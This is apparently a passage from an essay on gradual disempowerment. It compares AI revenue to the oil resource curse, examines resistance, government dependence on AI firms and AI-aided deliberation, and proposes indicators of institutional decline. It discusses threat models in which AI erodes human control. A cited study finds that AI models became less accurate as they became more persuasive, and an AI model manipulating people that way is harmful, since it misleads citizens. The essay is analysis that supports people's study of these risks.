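*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil harmed democracy. It also reports that between 1960 and 2008, no dictatorship with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico became a lasting democracy. In a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers, people monitored officials more closely when the money at stake came from taxes than when it was a windfall.

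The evidence is much weaker for countries that are already democracies. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, some find no effect, and some find that it harms only the poorer ones. A few scholars doubt the effect altogether. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over time and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy. Ross replies that their later results reverse once the analysis separates the years after 1980 from those before.

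Brazil provides a cleaner test, because a fixed formula divides offshore oil money among coastal municipalities and mayors cannot influence their share. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) covers 939 of these municipalities over four elections. Where local institutions were weak, a large increase in oil money, of one standard deviation, raised the mayor's chance of reelection by about 6.5 percentage points. Mayors there hired more staff and spent more on their campaigns. Where institutions were strong, the money made no significant difference.

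A weak democracy that discovers oil can fail for reasons other than the oil. Guyana discovered vast deposits in 2015, and its government refused for five months to accept that it had lost the 2020 election. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, blame ethnic division, winner-take-all elections and parties with little commitment to democracy, all of which predated the discovery.

So the comparison with oil gives more reason to worry about dictatorships becoming permanent than about established democracies collapsing. But Bhavnani and colleagues measured institutional strength mainly by how much tax a municipality collected from its own economy. If AI shrinks taxable income, it could reduce the tax collection that seems to have protected those towns.

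The comparison is also better evidence about political voice than about poverty. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing companies on the text their AI models process, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has made most citizens far richer than they would otherwise be. People could likewise live comfortably on AI's profits without being able to remove the government that distributes them.

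Oil's effect on democracy also depends on who gets the money. From 1960 to 1979, when foreign companies took much of the profit, dictatorships with oil were as likely to become democratic as those without. After governments had nationalized the industry, dictatorships without oil were almost three times as likely to become democratic as those with it. AI now resembles the earlier period, because private companies keep most of the profit. A heavy tax on AI, though meant to protect people, would make a government more like an oil state. *Position* recommends that legislators pass the tax soon, while they still need voters, but what they do with the revenue may matter more. Alaska has paid residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, and politicians who try to cut the payment meet fierce opposition.

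The comparison with oil may make AI look too safe in one respect, because AI might replace soldiers. Oil can only pay them, so even a very rich king has to worry about whether his guards will obey.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), by contrast, predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Such states cannot frighten an AI into obedience or appeal to its loyalty. Many also rely on economic growth to justify their rule, so they would have trouble with large numbers of angry, unemployed citizens. This is a real danger for a government whose AI is unreliable, but a smaller one for a government with obedient AI and enough money to keep people comfortable.

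### Whether people would put up with it

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that gradual disempowerment and similar scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse, as when rich companies buy political influence and become richer, but leave out feedback that would slow it down.

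Jedlička lists several social mechanisms that these scenarios omit or barely develop:

- People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to.
- People organize. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, in conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their work or independence.
- Early decisions are hard to reverse, as when Britain chose a standard railway gauge in 1846, so choices about AI made now could send countries down different paths.
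- The United States, China and the European Union have different institutions, and AI will probably not spread through them at the same speed or with the same results.
- Some people will become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will rebel against machines that seem to limit their freedom.

Together these could produce what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, perhaps before anyone has built it. The reaction could stop the technology or fail, and a government that crushed a revolt might end up stronger. Jedlička concludes that a smooth decline is less likely than a future with conflicts and sharp turns. The critique does not rule out disempowerment, and Jedlička admits it offers no complete model for predicting when a given mechanism will be decisive.

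Jedlička is right that people will resist, but the historical examples don't show that resistance will work. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, lost to a government that sent thousands of soldiers against them. Hollywood's writers did win limits on studios' use of AI in 2023, after a 148-day strike, but they won because the studios needed scripts and could not yet get good ones from anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of this kind of leverage, so a strike that succeeds now is only weak evidence that strikes will succeed when employers no longer need the strikers.

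It does suggest that people should use their leverage early. This is a harsher form of the Collingridge dilemma, in which the technology becomes more expensive to change and people may also lose the power to change it.

### Governments as customers

Ellul thought elected politicians would come to depend on experts who narrowed their choices. Those experts now include a handful of companies. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American federal agencies a year's use of their models for $1. By then the Defense Department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An agency that reorganizes its work around a model may find it hard to refuse a higher price later.

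A dispute in February 2026 tested this dependence. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, but allowed the Pentagon six months to replace them. OpenAI quickly agreed to supply the Pentagon instead. The government evidently could not drop a supplier overnight, but it could find another, so it depended more on the industry than on any one company. In March a federal judge blocked Trump's order while Anthropic's lawsuit continued, which showed that a court could still restrain the president.

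Governments can depend on AI companies for growth as well as for software. Neff says British ministers have staked their economic plans on AI, and that one suggested existing tools could raise productivity growth to 5 percent a year. Neff complains that anyone who proposes regulating the technology industry is immediately called an enemy of growth.

Smaller countries have less choice of supplier. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the "sovereign AI" that companies now offer to build for governments with the concessions that foreign oil companies once negotiated. Although AI companies are selling something, rather than buying what the country already has, the paper warns that a government can end up similarly vulnerable to a foreign company through a deal that promises it independence.

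AI companies and their investors also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws on AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who later helped write OpenAI's proposal for capability limits. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports regulation. The industry's groups did poorly in the midterms despite their spending. But people who want AI regulated now rely partly on an AI company to fund their campaign, which is uncomfortable even if the company is sincere.

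### AI that helps people decide

AI could also strengthen institutions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. In small groups, British participants each wrote a private opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The AI drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them and chose the one with the broadest support. The members criticized that statement, and the AI revised it.

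The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one of them, a member of each group also tried to write a statement that everyone could accept, and could earn a bonus for doing it well. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. Group members also agreed with each other more after the process than before. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, had similar results.

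A preference of 56 percent is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs. The participants never spoke to each other directly, and the AI did not check whether their opinions were based on facts. The participants also did not have to give anything up, and rival laboratories would find it much harder to agree on a statement that made one of them lose the race.

A larger trial in Kentucky involved real local decisions. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green suggested what the area should do over the next 25 years and cast more than a million votes on each other's ideas. AI from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped sort the results. At least 80 percent of voters agreed on more than 2,000 of the ideas. Participants volunteered, so they may not have been typical, and local officials did not have to follow their advice.

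Forecasting could help with the Collingridge dilemma by showing people some harms sooner. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, and the institute expected AI to catch up about a year later. But most of the test questions had answers within months, and a model that predicts next month's inflation well may still be poor at predicting the effects of a technology nobody has built.

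AI could also help states verify a treaty. An inspector who examines a rival's data center might learn commercial or military secrets, so the rival has reason to keep the inspector out. An AI could instead read the records inside the building, report only whether the owner had broken the rules, and then be erased. Both sides would first have to be confident that nobody had tampered with the AI, which is difficult when the best model comes from one of them.

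The same abilities can help people manipulate each other. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 AI models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 British people. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend better forecasting, faster democratic processes and AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests. A delegate preserves a person's influence only if that person can check what it does and replace it, because otherwise AI has taken over another job that people used to do.

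### What would count as evidence

Both sides can point to something in the present, so it helps to say in advance what each should expect:

| What to watch | Evidence that AI is weakening institutions | Evidence that institutions are coping |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | Governments live mainly on AI revenue and can cut people's payments without losing office | People have a legal claim to a share and vote out governments that reduce it |
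| Government work | Officials cannot explain or reverse what an AI decides | Agencies regularly change suppliers and overrule their models |
| Resistance | Strikes and protests stop having any effect as AI replaces workers | People win limits on AI even where employers could do without them |
| Elections | Candidates whom AI companies oppose nearly always lose | Voters elect them, and they pass laws that bind the companies |
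| Deliberation | Officials use AI mostly to persuade the public | Agreements that people reach with AI's help become law |

AI's effects will be hard to identify from economic figures. American workers' share of business income fell to about 54 percent in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, but much of the decline came before ChatGPT existed.

The evidence so far from elections and government work mostly favors the view that institutions are coping. Voters did not back the side the industry funded, and the Pentagon could change suppliers. But Kulveit and colleagues would expect this while AI still needs so much human help. A better test would be an industry or region where AI has replaced most workers. If the people there could still get laws passed against the wishes of the companies that replaced them, the argument for gradual disempowerment would be much weaker.
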